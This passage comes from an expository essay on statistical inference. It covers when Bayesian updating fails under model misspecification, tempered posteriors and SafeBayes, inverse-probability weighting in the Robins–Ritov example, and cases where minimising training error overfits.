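With half the cases at zero, Bayesian regression did badly on all three. The posterior was overconfident and favoured hypotheses with far too many covariates. In Grünwald and van Ommen's supplementary material, the squared error, averaged over all sample sizes up to about 100, is roughly three times that of the best hypothesis, or about 0.075. Always forecasting 0, the value on which the prior is centred, would have given an error of only 0.045, so Bayesian regression would have done better over these sample sizes by ignoring the data.

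The Bayesian eventually recovered, but much later with 100 covariates than with 50. This suggests that with unlimited covariates it would never recover, and the posterior would be inconsistent. Grünwald and van Ommen stress that their experiment does not prove this, because a computer can only try finite models and finite samples. A theorem by Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker guarantees recovery when the number of covariates is limited. Its conditions fail when the number is unlimited, but they are only sufficient, so their failure does not show that the posterior is inconsistent.

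The problem does not depend on fine details of the setup. Results were indistinguishable with a uniform prior on p and with other covariate distributions. Moving the cluster away from zero or giving it a little spread reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a version with polynomial curves, Bayesian inference performed very well when trained only on the cases outside the cluster, so the harm came from the cluster's points, which lay exactly on the right curve. Some changes to the prior did help. One recommended prior worked well with half the cases at zero but failed dramatically when that share was slightly higher. Fixing the noise variance at a value well above 1/40 also worked.

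Rianne de Heide found the same kind of overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution measurements from London, both of which appear to have uneven noise.

### How a mixture can beat every hypothesis in it

A Bayesian forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts of many hypotheses, and this average need not resemble any of them. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) gives a small example with three classifiers. In every case, one of the three, chosen at random, predicts the correct label. The other two are either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. Each classifier is therefore wrong a third of the time. A hypothesis that follows one classifier and assigns it the correct error rate has an expected log-loss of 0.64.

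Suppose now that the three classifiers get equal weight and each is treated as infallible. Half the time all three agree and are right, so the mixture's log-loss is 0. The rest of the time they split two against one and the majority is wrong, so the mixture gives probability 1/3 to the correct label and its log-loss is ln 3, or 1.10. The average log-loss is 0.55, lower than for any single classifier. But predicting the label with the higher probability under the mixture gives an error rate of 1/2, which is higher than for any single classifier.

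Something similar happens in the regression experiment. When all covariates are 0, a linear rule predicts its constant term, whatever its other coefficients are. Every hypothesis with a constant near 0 therefore fits the cluster, and the smaller its noise variance, the better it fits. A hypothesis with a small noise variance must also fit the ordinary cases closely, which it can do by using many covariates to fit their noise. Only about 25 of the first 50 cases are ordinary, so 50 coefficients are enough to fit their outcomes exactly.

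Many different sets of coefficients achieve such a fit. They all predict 0 at the cluster but disagree elsewhere, so averaging their predictions gives a narrow forecast at the cluster and a wide one for ordinary cases. No single hypothesis in the model can produce this forecast, because each has the same noise variance everywhere. The true noise does differ between the two kinds of case, so the mixture reflects a real difference that the best single hypothesis cannot.

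This can lower the log-loss even when the squared error is three times too high, as an invented example shows. Suppose the hypotheses in the posterior all have a noise variance of 0.005. For ordinary cases, the centre of their predictions misses the true regression function by 0.10 in mean square, and the individual predictions scatter around that centre with a variance of 0.145.

| | Best single hypothesis | Typical hypothesis in the posterior | Mixture |
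|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast variance at the cluster | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Forecast variance for ordinary cases | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.150 |
| Expected squared error | 0.025 | 0.148 | 0.075 |
| Expected log-loss | −0.43 | 13.0 | −0.63 |

Log-loss can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1. The mixture's log-loss is 0.40 higher than the best hypothesis's on an ordinary case and 0.80 lower at the cluster. The formula that ties low log-loss to low squared error holds for each hypothesis in the model, but it need not hold for the mixture, which lies outside the model.

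Bayesian inference therefore keeps its log-loss guarantee. In this experiment, its total log-loss can exceed that of the best hypothesis by at most about 3 ln n plus a constant, and 3 ln n is about 14 after 100 cases. If the posterior does not concentrate near the best hypothesis, the Bayesian mixture can stay within this bound only by forecasting better than that hypothesis much of the time. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log-loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. They add that standard Bayesian inference is fine for someone who only wants a low log-loss, as in data compression.

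Hypercompression is almost impossible when the model is right. Suppose the data come from a hypothesis h, and consider the ratio P_Bayes(data)/P_h(data). To find its expected value, we multiply it by P_h(data) and sum over all possible data. P_h cancels, leaving the sum of P_Bayes, which is at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 has probability at most e^(−K) of being at least e^K. So the probability that the Bayesian's total log-loss is at least K lower than h's is at most e^(−K).

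In the run that Grünwald and van Ommen plotted, the Bayesian's cumulative log loss was more than 30 nats below the best hypothesis's after about 90 cases. The Bayesian's own model gave a gap this large a probability below e^(−30), or less than one in ten trillion.

### A proof for classification

The regression experiment only suggests inconsistency, but Grünwald and Langford had already proved it for a more artificial classification problem. Their model has an infinite list of classifiers, each combined with an unknown error rate that is assumed to be the same for every kind of case. One classifier is good, with an error rate of, say, 0.2. The others each have an error rate of 0.3, because they guess independently at random on the 60 per cent of cases that are "hard" and are correct on the rest.

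About 60 of the first 100 cases are hard. Among the first 2⁶⁰ or so bad classifiers, one has probably labelled all 60 correctly by chance and made no errors. A prior whose weights fall about as slowly as possible gives that classifier a weight of around 2^(−60). The good classifier has made about 20 errors, and even with the best-fitting error rate it gives the labels a probability of only about 2^(−72). If the good classifier started with a substantial weight, and we ignore smaller terms, the lucky one ends up with about 2¹² times its posterior weight. With 1,000 cases the exponents are −600 and −722, so more data make the mistake worse, although a different bad classifier is the lucky one at each sample size.

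In general, if the best classifier has error rate μ, the most probable classifier can have any error rate up to H(μ)/2, where H(μ) is the entropy in bits of a coin with bias μ. For μ = 0.2 this limit is 0.36. Grünwald and Langford prove only a weaker result for a full Bayesian, who averages over all the classifiers: in a modified version of the problem, the error rate can stay near 0.26. They strongly suspect that it can be as high as for the most probable classifier. The limit for the most probable classifier also depends on the prior, and drops to H(μ)/4 if the prior weights fall as 1/k², where k is a classifier's place in the list. The argument then fails for μ = 0.2, but it still allows an error rate of 0.02 when the best classifier's is 0.01.

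Another method succeeds with the same data and the same prior weights P(c). For each classifier c, it adds a penalty to the error rate on the m training cases,

√( (ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / (2m) ),

and picks the classifier with the lowest total. This is a form of ERM, and Grünwald and Langford prove that it approaches the best error rate whatever the distribution of the data. In the example, the lucky classifier has no errors but a penalty of about 0.46, while the good classifier's total tends to 0.2. Bayesian inference charges for complexity too, but it sets the charge against the logarithm of a probability, and the same charge is too small when the aim is a low error rate.

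Bayesian inference can fail here even when the prior favours the good classifier, whose weight can be as close to 1 as one likes. It still fails with probability one if the good classifier is drawn at random from the prior. In the location problem of the previous section, by contrast, the prior gave too little weight to distributions near the truth.

Grünwald and Langford agree with critics that nobody is likely to meet this exact problem in practice. Critics also object that Bayesian inference was not designed for false models, and Grünwald and Langford reply that people use it with false models all the time. They also asked three Bayesians how they would turn the set of classifiers into a probability model, and all three chose the construction used in the proof.

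### Giving the data less weight

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes's rule:

posterior weight of h ∝ (prior weight of h) × P_h(data)^η.

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with η = 0 the posterior stays equal to the prior. Values in between give a tempered posterior. In the breakfast example from the first section, a tasty bowl raised the weight of each of four rules from 0.125 to 0.225 and lowered that of each of the other four to 0.025. With η = 1/2, the weights would have become 0.1875 and 0.0625.

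Tempering might look like mere caution, but there is a mathematical reason why it can restore consistency. Take the true distribution and multiply its density by

( P_h(y | x) / P_best(y | x) )^η,

where "best" is the best hypothesis in the model. Doing this for every h produces a new set of hypotheses. For h = best the factor is 1, so the new set contains the true distribution. If η is small enough, the total probability of each new hypothesis is at most 1, and the set is a legitimate model. When a user applies Bayes's rule to it in the ordinary way, the true distribution and the best hypothesis cancel, and what remains is the tempered posterior for the original model. The user therefore never needs to know either of them. Since the new model is correct, no mixture can have a lower expected log-loss than its best member, so hypercompression gives no advantage. The price is speed, because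 convergence with η = 0.1, for instance, can take about ten times as much data as the same argument would require with η = 1.

How small η must be depends on the unknown true distribution, so the user has to choose it from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the usual Bayesian ways of handling an unknown quantity, giving it a prior or picking the value that makes the data most probable, fail for η. The reason is clearer if we view Bayesian inference as sequential prediction. The model that makes the data most probable is the one with the lowest total log-loss. Philip Dawid and Jorma Rissanen pointed out in 1984 that choosing this model is therefore a kind of forward validation, repeated after every observation and scored by log-loss. When the learning rate is chosen this way, hypercompression improves the score. Hypercompression is strongest at η = 1 in these data, so the procedure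 tends to choose a value close to 1.

Their alternative, SafeBayes, also goes through the data in order but changes the score. For each candidate η, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, then records the average log-loss that a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior would have on the next observation. It chooses the η with the lowest total. SafeBayes thus averages the logarithms of the forecasts, whereas ordinary Bayesian scoring takes the logarithm of their average. A random draw is always one of the model's hypotheses, so its expected log-loss can't be lower than that of the best one. In the table above, the mixture scores −0.63 under the ordinary rule, but the same posterior scores 13.0 under SafeBayes, which would therefore choose a smaller η. A second version scores the hypothesis whose parameters are the posterior means, which also belongs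 to the model.

Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 learning rates between 1 and 1/256. With half the cases at zero, both versions of SafeBayes quickly found the right number of covariates. They needed about twice as many cases as in the control to reach the same squared error, as one would expect of a good method, since half the cases carry very little information. In the control, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference.

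They also ran a ridge regression, which always uses all 50 covariates and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Here, choosing η in the usual Bayesian way gave the best results of any method in the control but failed in the main experiment.

Methods from outside Bayesian statistics did not always do better. Several forms of cross-validation had severe problems when used to choose the number of covariates, as did AIC and BIC, two common model selection criteria. Leave-one-out cross-validation did very badly at choosing η when it used ordinary log-loss, but performed much like SafeBayes when it used either of the SafeBayes scores. It also achieved a low squared error when it scored predictions by squared error, but unlike SafeBayes, that version does not give a reliable estimate of how large the remaining error is.

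The evidence for SafeBayes is mostly experimental. The existing proof assumes a fixed limit on how many times more probable one hypothesis can make an outcome than another does, and linear regression with normal noise has no such limit. The proof also concerns an average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not the final one. The η that SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the data, even when the order has no meaning.

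### The choice of learning rate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed many other ways to set the learning rate, partly because they have different goals. Some want good predictions, while others want a 90 per cent interval for a parameter to contain the best value in 90 per cent of repeated samples. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) reviews the main approaches and notes that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the intervals for all parameters at once.

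Pei-Shien Wu and Ryan Martin compared several methods in 2023. According to Onizuka's *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), they found that no method resolves severe misspecification in every case, although one by Nicholas Syring and Martin tended to give good intervals. That method is slow because it repeats the whole analysis on many resampled data sets. Onizuka instead proposes a formula that compares how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum with how much the slope of the loss varies from one observation to the next. With log-loss, the two are equal when the model is correct, and the formula then gives η = 1. The formula relies on large-sample approximations around a single best parameter value, so it does not address a posterior that has settled in the wrong place.

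Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, agree that one cannot just give η a prior and learn it from the same data as the other parameters. They give it a prior but learn it from held-out data, using one score for estimating parameters and another for prediction. They also report a result by Yann McLatchie and colleagues that in large samples the predictions hardly depend on η, provided that it stays within bounds, so predictive scores carry little information about which value is best. In the regression experiment, however, the harm occurred at small and moderate sample sizes.

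In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) say that how to choose η in practice and what guarantees the resulting posterior has are open questions. They simulated a regression that wrongly omits one covariate and applied five selection methods to samples of up to 5,000 cases. As the sample grew, the values chosen by SafeBayes and by leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error approached a constant. Under Bayesian cross-validation, which uses log-loss, η shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. When η shrinks at that rate, the total weight of the data, η times n, stops growing, so adding cases no longer narrows the posterior.

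Another way to choose η is to use a posterior predictive check, in which the user simulates new data from the fitted model and checks whether the real data look unusual by comparison. Schyan Zafar and Geoff Nicholls suggested in 2024 taking the smallest η that passes such a check, and reported promising results on a complex model of how word meanings change. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that the check cannot be used to choose η for linear regression with normal noise and flat priors. If the noise variance is known, the posterior is centred on the same line whatever η is, and the check gives the same result for every η. If the variance is unknown and has the usual noninformative prior, the result depends on η, the number of cases and the number of coefficients, but not on the data.

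The user could therefore work out the chosen η before collecting any data, and it is typically the smallest value on the list. In Le's simulations, intervals that should have covered 90 per cent of new observations covered 97 to 99 per cent, and they were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from a learning rate chosen on held-out data. The theorem does not cover informative priors, but Le warns that using one does not by itself make the check reliable.

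### Checking the model instead

Many Bayesians would object that nobody should have kept this regression model. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, whom Grünwald and van Ommen cite, regard data analysis as a cycle of fitting a model, checking its predictions against the data, and then expanding or replacing it. On this view, updating by Bayes's rule is only one step, and the experiment shows what happens when someone updates without checking or revising the model.

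In this case the defence is strong. A simple plot would show that half the outcomes are exactly 0, and a model that allowed the noise to vary with the covariates would remove the problem. An analyst could also notice that the variance of the posterior's forecasts is very uneven, although it is constant under every hypothesis in the model. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that model checking is essential and that someone who wants to understand the data should revise the model. They recommend SafeBayes to such a user mainly as a warning, since a chosen η far below 1 indicates that something is wrong with the model or the prior.

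They disagree that a misfit should always lead to revising the model. Engineers filter spam with logistic regression and model language as if each word depended only on the previous few. They know these models are false and use them because they contain good predictors, so they learn nothing new from a check that reports a misfit. They need a method that finds the good predictor in the model. In the experiment, standard Bayesian inference failed to do this until it had a great deal of data.

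Expanding the model can also cause problems. Grünwald and Langford consider adding every possible classifier and every way in which the error rate might depend on the case. This would make the model correct, but learning it would probably take far more data. A smaller expansion would add only the mixtures of the existing hypotheses. In the three-classifier example, the best hypothesis in the expanded model is the equal mixture, and a posterior that converges to it will misclassify half of all cases instead of a third.

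## Bayesian estimation when the sampling probabilities are known

The regression model in the previous section was false. A Bayesian can also go wrong with a model that contains the truth, if the prior leaves no way to use something the user knows for certain. Robins and Ritov (1997) described such a problem in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, and the statistician Larry Wasserman later simplified it.

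Suppose a health service wants to know what share of its patients carry an antibody. It has a record X for each patient, with perhaps 100,000 entries, but the antibody test is expensive. The service draws 1,000 patients at random, and a computer program randomly decides whether to test each one, with probability π(X) of testing. This probability depends on the record in a complicated way, but the service wrote the program, so it knows π(X) for every patient.

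Let R be 1 if the patient has the test and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the patient carries the antibody and 0 otherwise. The service sees Y only when R = 1. Among patients with the same record, the coin toss is independent of Y. The unknown function θ(X) is the probability that a patient with record X carries the antibody. The goal is to estimate the population mean, which is the average of θ(X) over all patients.

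Clinical trials have the same structure when the chance of receiving a treatment depends on a patient's earlier measurements. Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014) restated the argument in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, a comment on work that tries to use these probabilities in Bayesian analysis.

### Weighting by the inverse of the probability

In the invented example below, patients who are more likely to carry the antibody are also more likely to have the test. The counts are expected values.

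| Group | Patients | π | Tests | θ | Positive tests | Positive tests ÷ π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often tested | 500 | 0.9 | 450 | 0.6 | 270 | 300 |
| Rarely tested | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 100 |

The population mean is 0.40, but 280 of the 500 tests are positive, a share of 0.56. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by counting each positive test 1/π times:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ RᵢYᵢ / π(Xᵢ).

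Each positive patient from the second group counts ten times, because they also represent nine similar patients who were not tested. The estimate is (300 + 100)/1,000 = 0.40.

The estimator is unbiased whatever θ is. For a patient with record x, the coin and the antibody are independent, so the expected value of RY is π(x)θ(x). Dividing by π(x) leaves θ(x), and averaging over patients gives the population mean.

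To bound the error, suppose that π is never below some positive number δ. Each term in the sum then lies between 0 and 1/δ. Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, apply Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for ERM, to show that with probability at least 1 − α the error is at most

√( ln(2/α) / (2nδ²) ).

For δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.43 with 1,000 patients and 0.043 with 100,000. It is loose, since the estimator's standard deviation in the example is 0.034 with 1,000 patients. But it holds for every θ at every sample size, however irregularly θ depends on the 100,000 entries.

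### Why the probabilities drop out of Bayes's rule

The Bayesian's hypotheses are the possible functions θ. Under each θ, the data for a patient with record x have probability π(x)θ(x) if the test is positive, π(x)(1 − θ(x)) if it is negative, and 1 − π(x) if there is no test. The factors involving π are the same for every θ, so they cancel, leaving θ(x) for each positive test and 1 − θ(x) for each negative test.

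So π can affect the posterior only through a prior that makes θ depend on π. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, explain why a Bayesian might see no reason for such a prior. Suppose a university uses everything it knows about its students to design a survey of their academic interests, and a statistician uses the same sample to estimate how many students are firstborn children. After writing down a prior, the statistician learns the sampling probabilities, which give no reason to change any belief about who is firstborn.

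Two natural priors that ignore π fail in the antibody example. One treats θ(x) for each possible record as an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With a billion possible records, someone with this prior is practically certain in advance that the population mean is within 0.0001 of 0.5. The 500 test results change this person's beliefs about at most 500 records, so their estimate of the mean stays at 0.5.

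The other prior treats the values of θ as draws from a common distribution with an unknown mean, so the test results also inform the estimates for untested patients. The estimate then moves to the share of positive tests, 0.56, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.52 to 0.60. This value is wrong, and more data only narrow the interval around it.

### What Robins and Ritov proved

Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores π is uniformly consistent. Uniform consistency means that, for any margin of error, there is a sample size beyond which the estimate is probably within that margin, whatever θ and π are. Such an estimator also cannot converge uniformly at any rate proportional to a power of n, however slow.

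Robins and Ritov use the randomisation probabilities in clinical trials to construct intervals that become arbitrarily short on average as trials grow and are guaranteed to contain the true treatment effect in 95 per cent of the trials a statistician analyses over a lifetime. They conclude that a statistician who ignores these probabilities cannot construct intervals with both properties.

Ritov and colleagues give a short proof of the main idea. Suppose that X is a single number between 0 and 1, and divide its range into so many tiny intervals that no two patients are likely to fall into the same one. In each interval, π is 3/4 in one half and 1/4 in the other, with no pattern as to which half is which. Now compare two possible functions θ:

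| | θ = 5/8 everywhere | θ = π everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who have the test | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of tests that are positive | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Population mean | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| Expected Horvitz–Thompson estimate | 5/8 | 1/2 |

In the second case, three quarters of the tests are on patients with π = 3/4, and 3/4 of these tests are positive. Of the remaining tests, 1/4 are positive. The overall positive rate is therefore 5/8, as in the first case. Anyone who ignores π sees the same kind of data in both cases, so they cannot tell whether the mean is 5/8 or 1/2. Using π, they can tell the cases apart by checking whether patients with π = 3/4 test positive more often than the others.

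The theorem covers every method that ignores π, including maximum likelihood, so it is not specific to Bayesian inference. It does not show that such a method fails for ever on any one θ, because the intervals in the proof become narrower as the sample grows. A blog post, *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), points out that if the number of possible records is finite, the posterior mean converges once there are enough observations of each. With a very large number of possible records, nobody could collect that much data.

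Ritov and colleagues note that the Bayesian estimator is more accurate than Horvitz–Thompson if θ belongs to a simple parametric family. Robins and Wasserman add that if π is 1/2 for everyone, a Bayesian with a suitable prior does as well as Horvitz–Thompson without using π.

Ritov and colleagues also prove a stronger version of Doob's theorem (see the section on misleading priors). Because a uniformly accurate estimator exists, any Bayesian's posterior converges at the same rate as that estimator for a set of functions θ that has probability one under their prior. The dispute is therefore about whether a user can safely dismiss the functions outside that set.

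### Are the exceptions rare?

Some Bayesians defended priors that ignore π. Longhai Li proposed a version of the second prior above, which gives the estimate (positive tests + 1)/(tests + 2). Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, show that as the sample grows, this approaches

population mean + (covariance of θ and π) / (average π).

In the antibody example the covariance is 0.08 and the average π is 0.5, so the error is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. Li's estimator is consistent only if θ and π are uncorrelated across patients, as Ritov and colleagues had pointed out.

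Stefan Harmeling and Marc Toussaint replied that if θ and π are chosen independently, an accidental correlation between them is very unlikely. This is true if each patient's values are drawn separately, but Ritov and colleagues show that it can fail when similar patients have similar values. The data then contain far fewer independent comparisons than patients, so θ and π can be strongly correlated by chance.

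They illustrate this with a related estimation problem, using two unrelated pictures from a software package, a fluid jet and a spine. They added noise to the first picture and estimated a weighted sum of its pixels, with the second picture as the weights. A Bayesian reconstruction of the first picture had a mean squared error about 65 per cent lower than the noisy version. But the weighted sum calculated from the reconstruction had a typical error of 19.01, compared with 1.04 for the sum calculated directly from the noisy pixels. Nearly all of the difference was bias, because the two pictures happened to be correlated.

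Even a weak correlation between θ and π matters in a large sample. Suppose θ has a standard deviation of 0.2 across patients, π has a standard deviation of 0.25 and an average of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.05. Li's estimator then has a bias of 0.005, about the same as its standard error after 10,000 tests. With more tests, the standard error shrinks but the bias remains. Correlations of this size are likely. In a phone poll, for example, older people may answer the phone more often than younger people and also give different answers.

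### Priors that use the probabilities

Other Bayesians use π in the analysis. The economist Christopher Sims suggested dividing the range of π into bands, assuming that θ and π are unrelated within each band, and estimating a separate average of θ for each. In the antibody example, the two groups serve as bands, and their estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 average to the correct 0.40. Sims also showed that a Bayesian could replace each patient's data with the number RY/π and model that number, which again gives roughly the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

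Robins and Wasserman accept that such methods work but call them "frequentist pursuit", meaning Bayesian calculations adjusted until they give the frequentist answer. "There is nothing wrong with it," they write, "but why bother?" They find it odd for a Bayesian to throw away data, as the second method does.

Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, extends the objection to methods like the first. An honest Bayesian who considers θ and π unrelated might still allow for a weak relation between them. But letting the average of θ in each band take any value implies a belief that the relation could be strong, which Ritov argues this person does not hold. The objection is fair for such a person, but a doctor who suspects that the program orders more tests for patients at higher risk has an honest reason to estimate the bands separately.

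A prior built for one question can also give wrong answers to others. Ritov and colleagues construct one under which the average of θ at a given π is 1/(1 + e^(−τ/π)), where τ is a single unknown number. Fitting τ to the data forces the weighted total of the predictions to match the weighted total of the outcomes, which reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. In the antibody example, the fitted τ is about −0.075. This gives averages of 0.48 for the often-tested group and 0.32 for the other, whereas the true values are 0.6 and 0.2. Their mean is exactly right, but the same posterior underestimates the difference between the groups, giving 0.16 instead of 0.4.

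*On that example of Robins and Ritov* instead uses a prior that ignores π and introduces π only after computing the posterior. The post treats the step from the posterior to the population mean as a separate question, and weights the posterior means by 1/π. The result resembles Horvitz–Thompson only if the prior is vague. In the post's model, if the prior variance equals the noise variance and each record occurs once, every outcome counts half as much as it should. The post acknowledges that a non-Bayesian solution is far easier to find.

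### Basu's elephants and the cost of weighting

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator has serious weaknesses of its own. Debabrata Basu illustrated them with a story about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply his weight by 50. The circus statistician insists on random sampling, so they agree to pick Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 with probability 1/4,900.

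Suppose that Sambo weighs 3 tonnes and the herd weighs 150. If they pick Sambo, as they almost certainly will, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 3 × 100/99, or about 3.03 tonnes. If they pick Jumbo, who weighs 5 tonnes, it is 5 × 4,900, or 24,500 tonnes. The estimator is unbiased because its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, average 150 tonnes, but none of them is close to the herd's true weight. The error bound doesn't help here, since δ is only 1/4,900.

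The Hájek estimator avoids this by dividing the weighted total of the outcomes by the total of the weights, Σ R/π, instead of by n. With one elephant the weights cancel, and the estimate for the herd is 50 times Sambo's weight, as the owner had planned. The Hájek estimate of a share also can't exceed 1, whereas the Horvitz–Thompson estimate can. If all 1,000 patients carried the antibody, π were 0.1 for each of them, and 110 were tested, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would be 1.1 and the Hájek estimate would be 1. Robins and Wasserman also criticise Horvitz–Thompson for using nothing in the patients' records except π, and recommend improved versions that combine the weights with a regression on the records.

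Datta and Polson used simulations to measure how much weighting increases estimation error. They used 1,000 possible records, samples of 100 units, and values of π evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99. They drew θ independently of π from four ranges and repeated each simulation 100 times. They also tested a "binned" version of Hájek's estimator, based on a suggestion by Ghosh, which replaces each π with the average in its band. The table gives the mean squared errors, multiplied by 100.

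| Range of θ | Li | Binned | Hájek | Horvitz–Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 2.22 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 3.09 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 2.27 |

Li's Bayesian estimator was the most accurate in every case. For θ between 0.6 and 0.9, its typical error was about 0.06, compared with 0.18 for Horvitz–Thompson. When π is as low as 0.01, a single positive outcome can raise the Horvitz–Thompson estimate by 1 in a sample of 100. But these simulations satisfy the assumption behind Li's estimator, because θ and π are unrelated.

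In a further simulation, Datta and Polson made θ depend partly on π, with π between 0.1 and 0.9, which biased Li's estimator upwards. By their formula, it would approach about 0.55 in large samples, when the true mean is 0.50. The binned estimator had the lowest mean squared error, below those of Li's estimator and both standard weighted estimators. An estimator can therefore use π without having the full variance of Horvitz–Thompson.

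### An ideal reasoner and a usable prior

*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is by a former "hardcore Bayesian" who had dismissed most inconsistency results as mathematical pathologies but could not dismiss this example. Defenders replied that Bayesian inference describes how someone with unlimited computing power should reason, and that people with limited powers should use whatever works, including Horvitz–Thompson. One compared it to the Carnot engine, an ideal that no real engine can match but that still explains what engines can do.

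They also argued that the example gives the Bayesian the wrong prior. Requiring an estimator to succeed for every θ amounts to requiring success against an opponent who chooses θ after seeing π. A Bayesian who thought such an opponent possible would have a prior in which θ depends on π, and so would have a good Bayesian reason to use π. A critic replied that no opponent is needed, because such problems arise all the time in estimating treatment effects.

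The defenders are right that the theorem does not refute the ideal. Like the uniform distribution over histories, a prior that draws θ separately for each of a billion records, independently of π, implies definite beliefs. If π varies across those records, anyone who holds this prior must be practically certain that the correlation between θ and π is below 0.001 in absolute value, and hardly anyone has grounds for that belief. A reasoner who could work out everything a prior implies would notice this before seeing any data and choose a prior that allowed for a correlation.

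Accepting this defence means admitting that the priors people can use are limited. With 100,000 entries in each record, nobody can list all the ways in which θ might depend on π, and a prior that gets the population mean right may get the difference between two groups wrong. It is convenient to assume that θ and π are independent, but users can't tell from the posterior when that assumption is false. In the antibody example, the interval from 0.52 to 0.60 would look the same if the true share were 0.56. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator needs only the testing probabilities and some assurance that none of them is too close to zero.

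## Problems where minimising training error fails and another method succeeds

ERM uses no prior, so its success depends on the hypothesis class. It can fail when the class contains every possible labelling of the inputs. In the breakfast example with 40 yes-or-no features, suppose that 80 per cent of all kinds of bowl are tasty, in no pattern, and that the eater has tasted 1,000 kinds. The rule "always tasty" has a risk of 0.2. ERM can instead choose a rule that labels those 1,000 kinds correctly and every other kind "not tasty". That rule is wrong about 80 per cent of new bowls. This is overfitting, in which a rule matches accidents of the training data that do not recur. The finite-class bound does not rule this out, because for a class this large it is useful only with trillions of cases.

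### Rich classes and penalties on complexity

The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to how easily a class overfits. Sterkenburg gives the standard example of the rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(αx), which have only one parameter, α. With α = 101π, the rule labels 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as plus, minus and plus. Other values of α produce the other seven possible labellings. If we extend the list with 0.0001, 0.00001 and so on, some value of α still fits any labelling, even 20 labels chosen by coin toss. The class can therefore label arbitrarily large sets in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

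For problems with two labels, a class of rules with finite VC dimension has uniform convergence, which means that with enough i.i.d. data the training errors of all its rules are close to their risks at the same time. ERM then succeeds, by the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, and if the VC dimension is infinite, no method has a guarantee for all distributions. ERM's failure on the class of all labellings is therefore no reason to prefer another method for that class.

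Defenders of ERM reply that the user can divide a rich class into smaller ones. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation does this with a sequence of classes, each containing the one before. It runs ERM on each class, adds to the training error a penalty that grows with the class's VC dimension, and keeps the rule with the lowest total. For the sine rules, with x between 0 and 1, the sequence could allow α up to 10, then up to 20, and so on. Each class has a finite VC dimension because sin(αx) changes sign at most α/π times in that range. Fitting 20 coin tosses can require an α of around 10²⁰, which would carry a large penalty.

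This also helps the eater who could not choose between the eight one-feature rules and all 256 rules. Suppose the lowest training error in each class equals the risk of its best rule, and the penalty is the finite-class bound. Then each class's lowest training error plus its penalty equals the ceiling calculated in the first section, so the eater uses the small class after 50 bowls and the large one after 200.

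The penalised method that succeeded in Grünwald and Langford's classification problem works in a similar way. The user still has to choose the sequence of classes, and how much data they need depends on how early a good rule appears in it. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no sequence of classes, each with finite VC dimension, includes every labelling. Penalties do not explain every success with rich classes, since large neural networks that are able to fit arbitrary labels can still predict well.

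### Many labels and a bad choice among perfect fits

With more than two labels, ERM can fail on a class of rules that another method learns easily. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*. Each rule in the class corresponds to a set A, and it labels every point in A with the name of A and every other point with a star.

A hypothetical town of 1,000 residents may have a secret society. When asked, members recite the full membership list, and everyone else answers "star". The task is to predict what a randomly chosen resident will say. Each possible membership list gives one prediction rule, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules.

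Suppose there is no society. After 100 random interviews, the record contains about 95 different residents, all of whom answered "star". ERM permits either of the following rules, because both have no training errors. One predicts "star" for everyone and is correct. The other assumes that everyone not yet interviewed is a member, and is wrong about roughly 90 per cent of the town.

A careful version of ERM predicts "star" for everyone until a member is interviewed, and then uses that member's list. A single member's answer reveals the correct rule, so the risk can be ε or more after n interviews only if each interview had a probability of at least ε of reaching a member and none of the n interviews did. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Sixty interviews are therefore enough for a risk below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however large the town is.

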